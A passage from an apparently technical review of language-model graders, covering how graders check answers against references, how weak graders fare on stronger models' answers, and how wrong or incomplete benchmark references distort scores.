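| Text whose meaning must match | 90.4 | 85.3 | 69.9 | 54.5 |

A grader has to find the final answer before it can compare it with the reference. A long response may mention several values, contradict its own conclusion or break off halfway. Li and colleagues' annotators marked a response wrong if it derived the right result but then stated a different one, and a grader that stops at the first number matching the reference will accept such a response. Using a larger model is a poor fix. Liu and colleagues found that GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 were much worse at recognising cut-off or endlessly repeating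 responses than at telling right answers from wrong ones. They caught the repetitions with a short script. In Zhao and colleagues' system, the rules for invalid or conflicting responses improved accuracy more than any other group of rules, although removing them lowered it by only 0.43 points. Telling the answering model to put its final answer in a fixed place prevents much of the problem.

Differences in notation are harder for small graders. Yan and colleagues found that graders often reject an unsimplified expression because it looks different, without working out whether it is equal to the reference. Larger models do this less, and so do models trained on the problem. Liu and colleagues raised the accuracy of their 7B grader from 84.0% to 86.7% by adding formulas rewritten in equivalent forms to its training data. An algebra program can settle many of the same cases with very little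 compute.

Ignoring too many differences in notation causes the opposite mistake. Zhao and colleagues developed their rules using questions that included one about the genotype of a corn plant. The reference is AaCCRr and the candidate is AaCCrr. A program that ignores capitalization, as many do, would treat these as identical, although R and r stand for different versions of a gene. Zhao and colleagues fixed this mistake with a rule that preserves capitals in scientific identifiers.

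Training a model to grade doesn't guarantee the right balance between strictness and tolerance. Li and colleagues gave graders QwQ-32B's complete responses and let them output only a few words. xVerify-9B, which was trained to grade, was more accurate than Qwen2.5-7B, which wasn't (91.0% against 83.5%), but it accepted fewer of the correct answers (84.8% against 93.7%). Since 45% of the answers were correct, these figures imply that xVerify accepted about 4% of the wrong answers and Qwen about 25%. In mathematics, xVerify accepted only 54% of the correct answers, so it would badly underestimate a model that was good at maths.

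Units and numerical precision are the clearest case for giving a grader tools. A small model can easily make a mistake when it converts electronvolts to joules without tools, but it can run code to do the conversion correctly. The 4B CoSineVerifier with tools scored 89.7% on SCI-VerifyBench, while a 32B version named CoSineVerifier-Label, which apparently gives only a verdict, scored 86.4%. The two may differ in other ways, so the tools may not explain the whole gap. The question still has to specify the required precision, for example "give three significant figures".

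Answers with several parts give a grader more chances to make a mistake. On questions whose answer is a sequence, Liu and colleagues found that no other grader of similar size to their 7B model scored above 0.40 on F1, the measure used in the Latvian and Lithuanian tests. Graders also reject correct lists because the items are in a different order from the reference. Larger models grade lists much better, as the table shows, and a program can compare lists item by item. But neither a larger model nor a program can determine whether the order matters, or whether one item from the reference is enough, unless the question makes it clear.

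Some comparisons require knowledge of the subject. Li and colleagues' annotators accepted "sodium chloride" for "NaCl", common names for systematic chemical names, and Latin names for everyday names of species. A grader that doesn't know a compound's common name can't tell from the reference that the two names match. Code doesn't help much either, and Zhao and colleagues' rules deliberately leave synonyms to the language model. With the same prompt, GPT-5.4 Mini led Qwen3 4B by 3.8 points on VerifierBench and 3.2 on SCI-VerifyBench. When both models were combined with the code rules, the gap on VerifierBench halved to 1.9 points, but the gap on SCI-VerifyBench rose slightly to 3.5. This would fit if the rules handled the mechanical comparisons and much of the rest required scientific knowledge, although Zhao and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

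Of these causes, missing knowledge is the one that a more capable grader most clearly fixes. But a low score in a specialist subject doesn't prove that the grader lacks knowledge. On Li and colleagues' biology questions, Qwen2.5-32B was right 61.5% of the time, the 7B model in the same family 68.7%, and a trained grader with only half a billion parameters 86.8%. The smallest model is very unlikely to have known the most biology. If synonyms are the only obstacle, the person who writes the reference can list them.

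### When nobody has settled what counts as a match

Most of the errors in Vaugrante and Hagendorff's study came from the 47 answers on which fewer than 90% of the combinations agreed. The researchers decided the correct verdicts for these by hand. Average accuracy on them was 64.4%, ranging from 33.7% for Gemini 3.7 Flash to 81.4% for gpt-oss-120b. As with VerifyBench-Hard, the average is bound to be low because the answers were chosen for dividing the graders.

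Even so, 64.4% is lower than a grader would score by rejecting all 47 answers without reading them. With one of the prompts, Gemini 3.7 Flash graded each answer twice and made 64 false acceptances, so at least 32 of the answers must be wrong, and rejecting all 47 would be right at least 68% of the time.

More capability doesn't seem to solve the problem. GPT-5.5 scored 63.5% on these answers, well below the older and smaller gpt-oss-120b. Graders did no better at their default reasoning effort (64.2%) than at a low one (64.5%). With only 47 answers, the ranking of models could easily change on another sample, but these results give no evidence that stronger graders would agree where weaker ones do not. Zhao and colleagues attributed most of the 80 disputed verdicts they reviewed to ambiguity or faulty labels, which also suggests that more capable graders wouldn't solve the problem.

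Instructions strongly affect which mistakes graders make. With Vaugrante and Hagendorff's shortest prompt, graders had to judge only whether the response was correct. With the longest, they also had to check the reasoning and fail a response for one critical error, even if its final answer looked plausible. Overall accuracy was 96.6% with the short prompt and 96.0% with the long one, but false acceptances fell from 81% to 52% of errors. On the 124 answers where agreement was high but not complete, the long prompt cut GPT-5.6 Terra's accuracy from 99.6% to 83.5%, and all of its errors were false rejections.

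Some of those rejections may have been justified. The labels for the 124 answers come from the majority of graders, so a grader that followed the long prompt and found a real flaw in the reasoning would count as mistaken if most of the others had looked only at the final answer. A response with a correct answer but a faulty argument should fail under the long prompt and pass under the other, so a developer has to choose between the prompts before measuring a grader's accuracy.

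Running two different graders is an easy way to find some of the answers that need such a decision. Two models with the same settings disagreed, on average, on 4.1% of the 600 answers and on 36.5% of the 47 ambiguous ones. Someone who checked only the disagreements would read about 25 answers, about 17 of them ambiguous, and would miss the other 30 ambiguous answers because both graders gave them the same verdict.

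## Whether answers from stronger models are harder to grade

Vaugrante and Hagendorff's ten graders all marked the same strong model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, so their results can't show whether a weaker model's answers would have been easier to grade. A grader might do badly on a strong model's answers because the questions are hard, the grader knows little about them, or the model's mistakes are difficult to spot. These causes tend to occur together. A model that is right 90% of the time makes most of its mistakes on hard questions, and a weak grader usually can't answer those either. A fair test has to compare different models' answers to the same questions.

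### Strong models' mistakes without a reference

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models answer about 4,400 questions on mathematics, college-level knowledge and logical reasoning, drawn from 12 benchmarks. Each model answered each question 64 times, and the models then graded one another's answers without references. To measure how often graders accepted wrong answers, the researchers used only questions that every model had answered wrongly at least once, and took one wrong answer from each model, so the strong and weak models' mistakes came from the same questions.

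Graders rejected fewer wrong answers as the answering model became stronger. This held in all three subjects and for nearly every grader, including two that reasoned at length before each verdict. Correct answers from stronger models were slightly easier to recognise.

In their survey, Gupta and Joshi report that the share of wrong answers rejected falls from 0.68 to 0.17 as the answerer gets stronger. The figures come from Zhou and colleagues' mathematics results, in which one grader, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama 3.1 8B and 17% of those from Qwen3-32B. This is one comparison from a grid of 225 pairings, so a fall this large may not be typical. Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-32B also come from the same developer and may share some mistakes, which could have made the fall larger.

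A grader that accepts 83% of wrong answers is almost useless as a filter. If a model answers correctly 90% of the time and the grader never rejects a correct answer, filtering reduces the share of wrong answers only from 10% to 8.4%. A better grader may not help much. Zhou and colleagues used graders to filter strong models' answers in mathematics, and the share of correct answers rose by at most about ten points with either GPT-4o or the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B as the grader.

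Zhou and colleagues explain the trend by the kinds of mistakes that models make. Weak models often contradict themselves, get simple arithmetic wrong or stop before giving an answer, and a grader can notice any of these without solving the problem. A strong model is more likely to overlook a case early on and reason correctly from there. The researchers had GPT-4.1 mini look for surface errors in nearly 99,000 wrong answers, and it found fewer of them in answers from more capable models.

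Harder questions made graders reject more correct answers, but had no consistent effect on how many wrong answers the ordinary graders accepted. Gupta and Joshi cite false rejection rates of 49.0% on the hardest quarter of questions and 0.6% on the easiest quarter, apparently for GPT-4o. Graders often worked out their own answer and compared the candidate answer with it. In 39.1% of the false rejections in the hard set, the grader's own solution contained a mistake.

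### Training on weaker models' answers

Many developers train small models to grade, using answers from whatever models exist at the time. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested how such graders handle answers from stronger models. On a large set of competition mathematics problems, the weak answerers were right 17% to 26% of the time and the strong ones 42% to 50%. Graders saw two answers from the same model, one right and one wrong, in both orders. They scored only if they picked the right answer both times, so guessing would score 25%. The weak and strong test sets used the same questions, none of which the graders had seen in training.

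The table gives the percentage of pairs judged correctly, using the training method that usually worked best.

| Grader | Untrained: weak / strong answerers | Trained on weak answerers: weak / strong | Trained on strong answerers: weak / strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.8 / 27.8 | 58.5 / 55.3 | 57.6 / 59.3 |
| Ministral 8B | 33.8 / 29.1 | 56.7 / 53.3 | 58.8 / 60.9 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 40.8 / 38.0 | 71.4 / 65.2 | 68.5 / 71.1 |

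Every grader trained on weak models' answers did worse on strong models' answers. Across all three training methods, accuracy fell by an average of 3.6 points for the trained graders and 3.5 points for the untrained ones. Singh and colleagues present the trained graders' drop as a failure to generalise from the training data, but strong models' answers seem to have been harder for these graders even before training, and training on weak models' answers did not change that.

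Training graders on strong models' answers reversed the gap in difficulty between strong and weak models' answers in eight of nine cases. It also raised accuracy on strong models' answers by 0.3 to 7.6 points compared with training on weak models' answers. So the difficulty isn't fixed, and some of it probably comes from unfamiliarity. The effects are also far smaller than the fall from 68% to 17%, perhaps because a grader that sees a right and a wrong answer side by side can look for where they differ.

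### Favouring the better model

When two answers come from different models, a grader can rely on signs of quality instead of checking the answers. In *From Calculation to Adjudication*, Stephan, Zhu and colleagues (2024) gave graders pairs of answers to mathematics questions and asked whether both, neither or only one was correct. On the hardest of the three question sets, Llama 3.1 70B gave the right verdict for 72% of the pairs with exactly one correct answer. Its accuracy sometimes approached 100% when the better model was right, but graders often scored below 20% when the weaker model was right.

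Stephan and colleagues could predict 70% to 75% of the verdicts from simple features of the text, such as sequences of nouns and verbs. They suspect that better models write in a recognisable, more convincing style.

Relying on style can work well on average. If one model is right 80% of the time and the other 40%, and their mistakes are independent, the better model is right in 86% of the pairs with exactly one right answer (0.48 out of 0.56). A grader that always chose the better model would score 86% on those pairs without checking any mathematics, but it would be wrong whenever only the weaker model was right. Graders can therefore rank models well and still give unreliable verdicts on individual answers, as Stephan and colleagues found. In *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), models from the preceding half-year compared answers from newer models, and these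 comparisons predicted the newer models' capabilities better than scores given to answers one at a time.

The results from Zhou et al., Singh et al. and Stephan et al. all concern grading without a reference. They show that a strong model's wrong answer can mislead a grader that has to judge the reasoning. A grader that has the correct answer has a different task, which is to check whether the model's answer matches it.

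### Solving and grading

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Competence, Not Accuracy*, describe unaided grading with a simple model. The grader privately solves the question, gets it right with probability *c*, and accepts a candidate only if it agrees with this private answer. It therefore accepts correct answers with probability *c*. If a question has *k* possible answers and wrong ones are equally likely, it accepts a wrong candidate with probability (1 − *c*)/(*k* − 1). The difference is *J*, the factor by which grading errors shrink the real differences between models:

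*J* = *c* − (1 − *c*)/(*k* − 1)

With four options and a grader that is right 25% of the time, *J* is 0, so its verdicts carry no information. When answers are free-form, *k* is very large and *J* is close to *c*. But if the grader and the answerer tend to make the same mistakes, the second term has to be replaced by *s*, the share of wrong candidates that agree with the grader's private answer:

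*J* = *c* − *s*

Under this model, the capability gap is a poor guide to how well a grader does unaided. The gap is 20 points when the grader can answer 10% of the questions and the answerer 30%, and also when they can answer 70% and 90%. If their mistakes are independent and the answers are free-form, *J* is about 0.1 for the first grader and 0.7 for the second. The answerer's strength affects *J* only if it changes *s*.

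Real graders accept more wrong answers than this model predicts. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 83% of Qwen3-32B's wrong answers in mathematics. For this to fit the prediction, Qwen2.5-72B would have had to reach the same wrong answer independently 83% of the time. More likely, the written solution misled it. In early trials by Zheng and colleagues, candidate answers also misled GPT-4 on problems it could solve separately.

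Zhou and colleagues compared whole models and found a strong, nearly linear relationship overall between solving ability and grading ability. On mathematics questions of medium difficulty, better solvers were steadily better graders. On hard questions, however, which models solved in 10% to 30% of attempts, the graders' balanced accuracy levelled off at about 65%, where guessing gives 50%.

The relationship is less clear for individual questions. In *Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025), 11 models graded answers from three generally weaker ones. All 11 had higher F1 scores on questions they had answered correctly themselves. For Llama 3.1 405B on MMLU-Pro, F1 was 89% on those questions and 33% on the rest. But once Lin and colleagues controlled for whether the graded answer was correct, solving a question was only weakly correlated with grading answers to it correctly.

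A grader's F1 can be lower on hard questions even if it grades them the same way as easy ones. For example, if a grader accepts 95% of correct answers and 60% of wrong ones, its F1 is 0.94 on easy questions, where 90% of the candidate answers are correct, but 0.44 on hard questions, where 20% are. A generous grader can therefore score well when most answers are correct. Lin and colleagues' graders were generous. The share of answers they marked correct was 11 to 22 percentage points higher than the share that really were.

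Knowing the answer still helps a grader, as Krumdick and colleagues showed using pairs with a fixed share of correct answers. Lin and colleagues also found that solving and grading became much more closely linked when each grader wrote its own answer and used it as a reference.

### Why a reference should help, and where it may not

A grader with a correct reference can use it instead of its own answer. In Chen and colleagues' model, a grader that then compares answers with the reference perfectly behaves as if *c* were 1 and *s* were 0, so *J* is 1 whether the answerer is weak or strong. Even if a derivation is persuasive, the grader can see that its final answer of 2.89 J/K differs from a reference of 0 J/K.

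Zhou and colleagues' own method depends on models being able to compare an answer with a reference. When an algebra program couldn't read an answer or marked it wrong, they checked the answer with other programs and had GPT-4.1 mini and Qwen2.5-72B compare it with the reference. Qwen2.5-72B had accepted 83% of Qwen3-32B's mistakes when grading without the reference, but they let it help decide which answers were correct once it had the reference.

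A reference answer also makes the grader's ability matter less. In *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), 11 of 14 fast, specialised graders scored about as well as Claude Opus on JudgeBench when they had a reference.

Still, a strong model's answers could remain harder to grade for at least three reasons. The first is that the model may write correct answers in unfamiliar forms. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) reports that rule-based graders, even with the reference, reject more correct answers as the answering model improves. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) attributes a similar finding to stronger models formatting their correct answers in more varied ways. Language models should handle this variety better than rule-based graders, but small ones have trouble with rewritten formulas.

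Strong models' mistakes may also resemble the reference more closely. Suppose the reference is "*n* = 3 or *n* ≥ 5". A weak model might answer "*n* = 7", while a strong one that missed a single case might answer "*n* ≥ 5". Both are wrong, but a careless grader is more likely to accept the second, especially after reading two pages of sound algebra before it. A developer can remove the algebra by showing the grader only the final answer. The grader then can't detect a faulty argument that reaches the right result, but comparing final answers wouldn't have detected it anyway.

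A strong model may add correct material that isn't in the reference, which the grader has to judge without the reference's help. *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023) suggests that BERTScore, an automatic measure of how similar two texts are, may work poorly when a model's answer contains more information than the reference. It also found that none of the automatic graders it tested ranked the answering systems in the same order as people did, but those graders date from 2023 and the best was GPT-3.5.

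### Studies that vary the answerer and supply a reference

Few studies report a grader's errors separately for weaker and stronger answerers when the grader has the reference. The closest is *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (Han, Zhou and Yuan, 2026). They wrote 755 questions about perovskite solar cells, such as what the median efficiency of a certain type of cell is, and computed the answers from a database of 45,441 laboratory records. Six systems, all using Qwen3-14B, answered the questions. One relied on memory alone, four searched the literature in different ways, and one could also query the database. Their accuracy ranged from 4.2% with memory alone to 52.6% with the database.

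Claude Opus 5.5 and two small Qwen3 models graded the answers. When the graders had a reference, they also had a rule for how close a number had to be to match it. All figures are percentages.

| Grader | Wrong answers accepted, unaided | Wrong answers accepted, with reference | Correct answers rejected, unaided | Correct answers rejected, with reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11.1 | 0.1 | 30.7 | 2.3 |
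| Qwen3-14B | 45.7 | 10.3 | 41.1 | 16.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.0 | 17.0 | 22.4 | 7.3 |

Giving Opus the reference almost eliminated the effect of a better answerer. Without the reference, Opus accepted 46.6% of the database system's wrong answers, but only 6% to 11% of those from the systems that searched the literature. The database system's mistakes were often coherent, such as computing a mean where the question asked for a median. Seeing the database queries and their results reduced Opus's false acceptance rate on these answers to 26.0%. With the reference, the rate was 0.8%, or about three answers.

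The small graders are closer to the case of a weak model judging a strong one. Qwen3-14B answered 4.2% of the questions correctly from memory, so when it graded the database system, the capability gap was about 48 points. Over all six systems, the reference raised its *J* from 0.13 to 0.73, but its error rates were still high, perhaps because some comparisons involved lists of papers or trends over several years. It ranked two of the 15 pairs of systems in the wrong order. Four of the six systems had similar accuracies, so this isn't strong evidence that its error rates varied between systems.

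Strong answerers are not always the hardest to grade, even without a reference. When the small graders had no references, they accepted the largest share of wrong answers from the worst system, which answered from memory without sources. Qwen3-14B accepted 67.9% of that system's wrong answers and 53.9% of the database system's, while Qwen3-8B accepted 91.3% and 72.3%. Both graders ranked the system without sources first. A model may readily accept its own guesses or those of a closely related model.

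Han and colleagues varied the information available to one model, not its ability, and a more capable model might make other kinds of mistakes. The remaining evidence comes from checks that researchers made on their graders while studying something else.

In *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol graded four leading models on how completely they recalled obscure facts, apparently against known answers. It agreed with people on 92.8% of answers from the best model, Kimi K3, and 93.4% from the worst, Claude Opus 4.8. But people's scores for the four models differed by only about nine points, so a trend would be hard to see. In *Evaluating Hallucinations in Chinese Large Language Models* (2023), GPT-4, given example answers, agreed with people on 98% of answers from Baichuan2-13B, 91% from ChatGLM-pro and 97% from GPT-4 itself. Agreement did not fall steadily as the models being graded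 improved.

*AutoEval-Video* (2023), a benchmark of questions about videos, found that accuracy in grading a strong model's answers depended on how detailed the guidance was. GPT-4 graded answers using rules written for each question. On 50 answers from GPT-4V, accuracy was significantly lower than across all answerers for a single human grader, for GPT-4 with general instructions and for GPT-4 with an early version of the rules. With the final rules, revised after people looked for answers that would be graded wrongly, GPT-4's accuracy was 96.6%, close to its 97% across all answerers. Fifty answers are too few to settle the matter, but the result fits the idea that a strong model's answers are harder to grade mainly when the grader has to fill gaps in its guidance.

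### The missing experiment

None of these studies had graders use a reference to grade models of clearly different ability, some of them known to be stronger than the graders. Benchmarks such as VerifierBench contain answers from dozens of models, but they mainly compare graders, so they usually combine results across the models that wrote the answers.

An experiment to fill this gap would use questions with one carefully checked correct answer, some in words and some in numbers. Several models from different developers, ranging from weak to strong, would answer each question many times. The graders would answer the same questions, to show how their ability compared with that of each model they graded. Each grader would mark the same answers with and without the reference, seeing either the full response or only the final answer. People who did not know which model had written each answer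 would decide the correct verdict on it.

To keep hard questions from distorting the comparison, the researchers could follow Zhou and colleagues and measure false acceptances only on questions that every answerer had got wrong at least once, and false rejections only on questions that every answerer had got right at least once. They would then calculate how much of the strong answerer's advantage the reference removes. If *a* is the false acceptance rate, this is

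(*a*ₛₜᵣₒₙ₉ − *a*ᵥᵥₑₐₖ) without the reference − (*a*ₛₜᵣₒₙ₉ − *a*ᵥᵥₑₐₖ) with the reference

The second difference matters most for anyone who wants to use a weak grader. If it is close to zero, error rates measured on today's models should also apply to stronger ones, at least for the kinds of mistakes tested. If it grows as the answerer gets stronger, developers will have to measure the rates again for each new model. The researchers should make the same comparison for false rejections, because most of a strong answerer's answers are correct.

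Strong models make few mistakes, which is the main obstacle to measuring whether their answers are harder to grade. Researchers need about 1,500 independent wrong answers from each model to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a false acceptance rate of 3% from one of 5%, at the usual 5% significance level. A model that is right 90% of the time would have to answer about 15,000 questions to produce that many. Models would make mistakes more often on harder questions, but the reference answers to those questions are also the most difficult to check.

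## When the reference is wrong, incomplete or disbelieved

A reference can make up for what a weak grader doesn't know only if the reference is right and the grader follows it, and neither is guaranteed. Researchers can test whether graders follow references by giving them false ones.

### Whether graders follow the reference

*Judging Against the Reference* describes such a test on about 3,450 questions from four sets: NQ-Open (questions that people typed into Google), PopQA (facts about famous and obscure people and things), SciQ (school science) and FreshQA (facts that change at different speeds). The researchers replaced each reference in two ways. A random swap used an answer of the same type from another question, which changed the number of University of California campuses from 10 to 126. A plausible swap used a believable wrong answer from GPT-5. For a question about what Iceland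 consists of, "volcanoes" became "glaciers". GPT-4o wrote one sentence with the original answer and one with the swapped answer, and 13 graders compared both sentences with each reference.

A grader that follows a swapped reference should accept the false sentence and reject the true one. The table shows how nine of the graders did on SciQ with random swaps. All figures are percentages, and a verdict counts as right if it agrees with the reference.

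| Grader | Right verdicts, original reference | Right verdicts, swapped reference | False answers accepted, swapped reference | True answers accepted, swapped reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97.6 | 95.3 | 98.8 | 8.2 |
| Qwen3 30B with reasoning | 99.0 | 85.2 | 94.4 | 25.4 |
| Qwen3 4B with reasoning | 98.3 | 58.3 | 92.7 | 76.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 99.5 | 57.2 | 18.2 | 3.8 |
| Qwen3 4B | 99.1 | 54.7 | 18.3 | 8.8 |
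| GPT-4o | 98.5 | 49.8 | 14.0 | 14.5 |
| Qwen3 30B | 98.6 | 49.3 | 14.7 | 16.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0 | 36.2 | 30.3 | 57.9 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 92.7 | 35.1 | 47.1 | 76.9 |

The graders failed in different ways. Qwen2.5 72B often judged answers by whether they were true, accepting more true answers than false ones. Qwen3 4B with reasoning accepted most answers of both kinds. GPT-4o rejected about 86% of both, so its verdicts gave almost no information about whether an answer matched the reference or was true.

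Larger models were not reliably better at handling swapped references. Swapping the references lowered accuracy by 42 points for Qwen2.5 7B, 49 for the 32B model and 58 for the 72B. For Llama 3.1, the fall was 48 points for the 8B model and 41 for the 70B. The researchers suggest that extra capacity may make a model rely more on what it already knows, which would offset any improvement in following instructions. Training a model to reason reduced the fall from 49 points to 14 for Qwen3 30B, but only from 44 to 40 for Qwen3 4B.

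None of these graders was weak on SciQ. Even Qwen3 4B's own answers agreed with the original references on 925 of the 1,000 questions. A grader that doesn't know the answer has less reason to reject a false reference, and the other results support this. Graders disregarded a swapped reference more often when it named a famous person than when it named an obscure one. They also followed false references more readily for fast-changing facts than for settled ones.

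The most useful result for weak graders comes from NQ-Open questions that a grader had answered wrongly. When the researchers replaced the original reference with the grader's own wrong answer, the grader's accuracy was nearly the same. It followed a reference that contradicted its answer about as well as one that matched it. Lack of knowledge can therefore make a grader more likely to follow a reference, and it does so on the questions where the grader most needs one. A firmly held misconception could still be a problem.

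Changing the judge's instructions helped only a little. Telling GPT-4o to rely solely on the reference reduced its fall in accuracy on SciQ from 48.7 points to 34.1, while asking it to reason step by step increased the fall to 66.2. The researchers read 50 cases in which step-by-step reasoning had turned a right verdict into a wrong one, and in all 50 GPT-4o had used its own knowledge. In one, the reference named the American actor Bing Russell as Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*. GPT-4o rejected a matching answer because the enemy should have been Shere Khan.

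Real references are rarely that absurd, so the plausible swaps better reflect practice. With those, GPT-4o's accuracy on SciQ fell from 99.1% to 77.1%, while GPT-5's fell only from 99.4% to 98.1%. Qwen2.5 72B accepted 97.3% of the false answers that matched the reference, but also 59.2% of the true ones that contradicted it. Some of that 59.2% was due to general leniency, since the model accepted 30.6% of the plausible wrong answers even with the true reference.

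### When the grader is right to disobey

GPT-4o's verdict on Mowgli's enemy was a mistake if its job was to match answers against the reference, but correct if its job was to judge whether the answer was true. Krumdick and colleagues used the second standard to study graders that depart from the reference. They had people edit correct references to give a wrong final answer in the same style, then measured how well graders using the edited references agreed with human verdicts based on the correct ones.

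On the questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, average kappa was 0.46 without a reference and 0.21 with a wrong one. The drop was largest on questions that the individual grader had answered correctly, where kappa fell from 0.56 to 0.22. On questions that the grader had answered wrongly, kappa barely changed, from 0.22 without a reference to 0.24 with a wrong one.

A grader that always followed the wrong references would reject almost every response and have a kappa of about 0. The graders accepted some responses, although the prompt stated that the reference was always correct. Most of these acceptances were mistakes, such as claiming that a response agreed with the reference when it didn't. But GPT-4o was the only grader that sometimes identified the reference as wrong and disregarded it. In one case, the reference confused annuities, which pay a regular income, with IRAs, which are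 American retirement savings accounts. GPT-4o pointed out the errors and accepted an accurate response from Phi-4.

### How often references are wrong

Krumdick and colleagues checked the 40 references that GPT-4 wrote for MT-Bench's maths and reasoning questions and found that 15 were incorrect or inconsistent. "Inconsistent" means that the final answer was right but the reasoning was invalid, so fewer than 15 may have had a wrong final answer. One question asks for the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3). GPT-4 dropped a minus sign, got an area of 0 and concluded that the three points lie on a line. The area is 3, so a grader that followed the reference would mark the correct answer wrong.

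Experts can make such mistakes too, and choosing questions that models fail can concentrate these mistakes in a benchmark. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and colleagues (2026) report in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* that contributors to Humanity's Last Exam first had to show that leading models failed their question. If a question's reference is wrong, a model that answers correctly counts as failing, so this filter keeps nearly every question with a wrong reference while removing many with correct ones.

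The filter can greatly increase the share of questions with wrong references. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed. Suppose each attempt was a separate question and only 4% had wrong references. If all 2,800 of those passed, they would make up 22% of the 13,000. Reviewers with graduate degrees could still remove them, but they spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check the answer fully, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

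That article covers a July 2025 audit by FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI tools for science. FutureHouse used human reviewers and AI to compare the biology and chemistry answers with published literature, and judged about 29% of them wrong or misleading. Scale AI, one of the benchmark's developers, later ran its own checks and put the error rate at 18%. Deciding what counts as an error in such specialised questions takes judgment, so some disagreement is expected.

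The largest review is *HLE-Verified*, a project from the Chinese company Alibaba. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) approved 668 of the 2,500 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Not all of the other 1,832 references were wrong, because some revisions corrected only the wording of the question or the worked solution, which graders normally don't use.

The study's scores allow a rough estimate of what share of the text-only questions had changed, either in the question itself or in the answer. Seven models gained 8 to 12 points on all the text-only questions and 30 to 40 points on the changed ones. If scores on the other questions stayed the same, the share that changed is the first gain divided by the second, which is about 26% for five of the models and 24% and 29% for the other two. The share of wrong references among the revised questions must be lower, because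 some changes were to the question alone, but the uncertain group may contain more wrong references.

Models helped to propose the revisions, so the new references could be biased towards answers that models tend to give. However, experts made the final decisions, and Alibaba's own Qwen3-Max gained 34 points on the revised questions, about the same as other companies' models. The revisions separated two models that had tied but otherwise left the overall ranking of the seven models unchanged. Wrong references can therefore change scores a lot without changing which model comes first.

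### The ceiling on a strong model's score

Suppose that 8% of references are wrong and the grader obeys them all. An answerer that is always right will fail every one of those questions, so it can score at most 92%. More generally, let *e* be the share of wrong references, *p* the answerer's accuracy on questions with correct references, and *m* the chance that its answer matches a wrong reference. If the grader makes no matching errors,

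measured score = *p*(1 − *e*) + *me*

For the perfect answerer, *p* is 1 and *m* is 0. A less accurate model can score higher by making the same mistakes as the people who wrote the references, perhaps because it learned from the same textbooks. If it correctly answers 97% of the questions that have correct references and matches half of the wrong references, it scores 0.97 × 0.92 + 0.5 × 0.08 ≈ 93.2%.

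Wrong references also account for a larger share of a strong model's apparent mistakes than of a weak one's. Suppose that *m* is 0 and that a model is equally accurate whether or not the reference is correct. If it is right 50% of the time, it scores 46%, and wrong references cause only 4 of the 54 points it loses. If it is right 96% of the time, it scores 88.3%, and wrong references cause nearly 8 of the 11.7 points it loses, so about two thirds of its apparent mistakes are correct answers.

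Ordinary grading errors add to this problem. A grader with a false acceptance rate of 3% and a false rejection rate of 5%, both measured against the references, would give the perfect answerer 87.6%. Rogan and Gladen's correction, which adjusts the score using those two rates, would raise it to 92% instead of 100%. If the people who check the sample of verdicts trust the same references as the grader, the correction can't account for errors in the references.

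### Correct answers that the reference leaves out

A grader that always follows the reference rejects every correct answer when the reference is wrong, but only the unlisted correct answers when the reference is incomplete. Zhai and colleagues mention valid but unanticipated answers as one way that a flawed question can penalise a model, though they don't report how common such answers are. Stronger models are probably more likely to give them.

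A question may have a correct answer that the reference omits. For example, a chess problem normally has one intended first move, and composers call an unintended move that also works a "cook". If the reference gives only the intended move, a grader that just compares answers with the reference will reject the cook.

An answer may also be more accurate than the reference. Suppose a physics question asks for the period of a one-metre pendulum released from 60 degrees. The school formula, which assumes small swings, gives 2.01 seconds, but the true period is about 2.15 seconds. If the reference uses the school formula, a model that calculates the period more accurately will give an answer 7% away from the reference, which is outside any reasonable tolerance. A weaker model that applies the school formula without accounting for the angle will pass. The question's author can avoid this by asking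 for the small-angle approximation or by using the accurate period as the reference.

A correct reference can also become outdated. In March 2025 the official count of Saturn's known moons rose from 146 to 274, so a grader following a reference written in 2024 would reject an up-to-date answer. On FreshQA, graders followed false references most readily when the facts change quickly, which suggests that they are least likely to notice this kind of error. Adding a date to the question, such as "as of January 2024", keeps the reference correct, but a model that ignores the date and gives the current number will then be wrong.

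### When a weak grader should overrule the reference

A grader that always follows the reference repeats its errors. Letting the grader overrule the reference whenever it disagrees means relying on the grader's own knowledge, and a weak grader needed a reference because it lacked that knowledge. Which approach leads to more mistakes depends on how often the references are wrong and how well the grader can tell when they are.

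Take an answerer that is always right. Each time the grader overrules a wrong reference, it turns a false rejection into a correct acceptance. Each time it overrules a correct reference, it does the opposite. Let *d* be the share of wrong references that it overrules, and *f* the share of correct ones. Overruling improves the verdicts on balance only if

*de* > *f*(1 − *e*)

If 8% of references are wrong and the grader catches half of them, overruling references adds more errors than it removes once the grader also overrules more than about 4.3% of the correct ones. GPT-4o answered 68% of Krumdick and colleagues' finance questions correctly, so if it overruled every reference that contradicted its own answer, it would overrule about 32% of the correct ones. Even if it also caught every wrong reference, it would make more than three verdicts wrong for each one it corrected, and a less capable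 grader would do worse.

Overruling the reference makes more sense when references are poor and the questions are easy for the grader. If 15 of 40 references are wrong, a grader that catches half of them corrects more errors than it introduces, as long as it overrules fewer than 30% of the correct ones. GPT-4o could probably catch the wrong reference on the triangle question, because (−1, 1) is plainly not on the line through the other two points. But wrong references are more likely to survive review on very hard questions, where a weak grader is least likely to recognise them.

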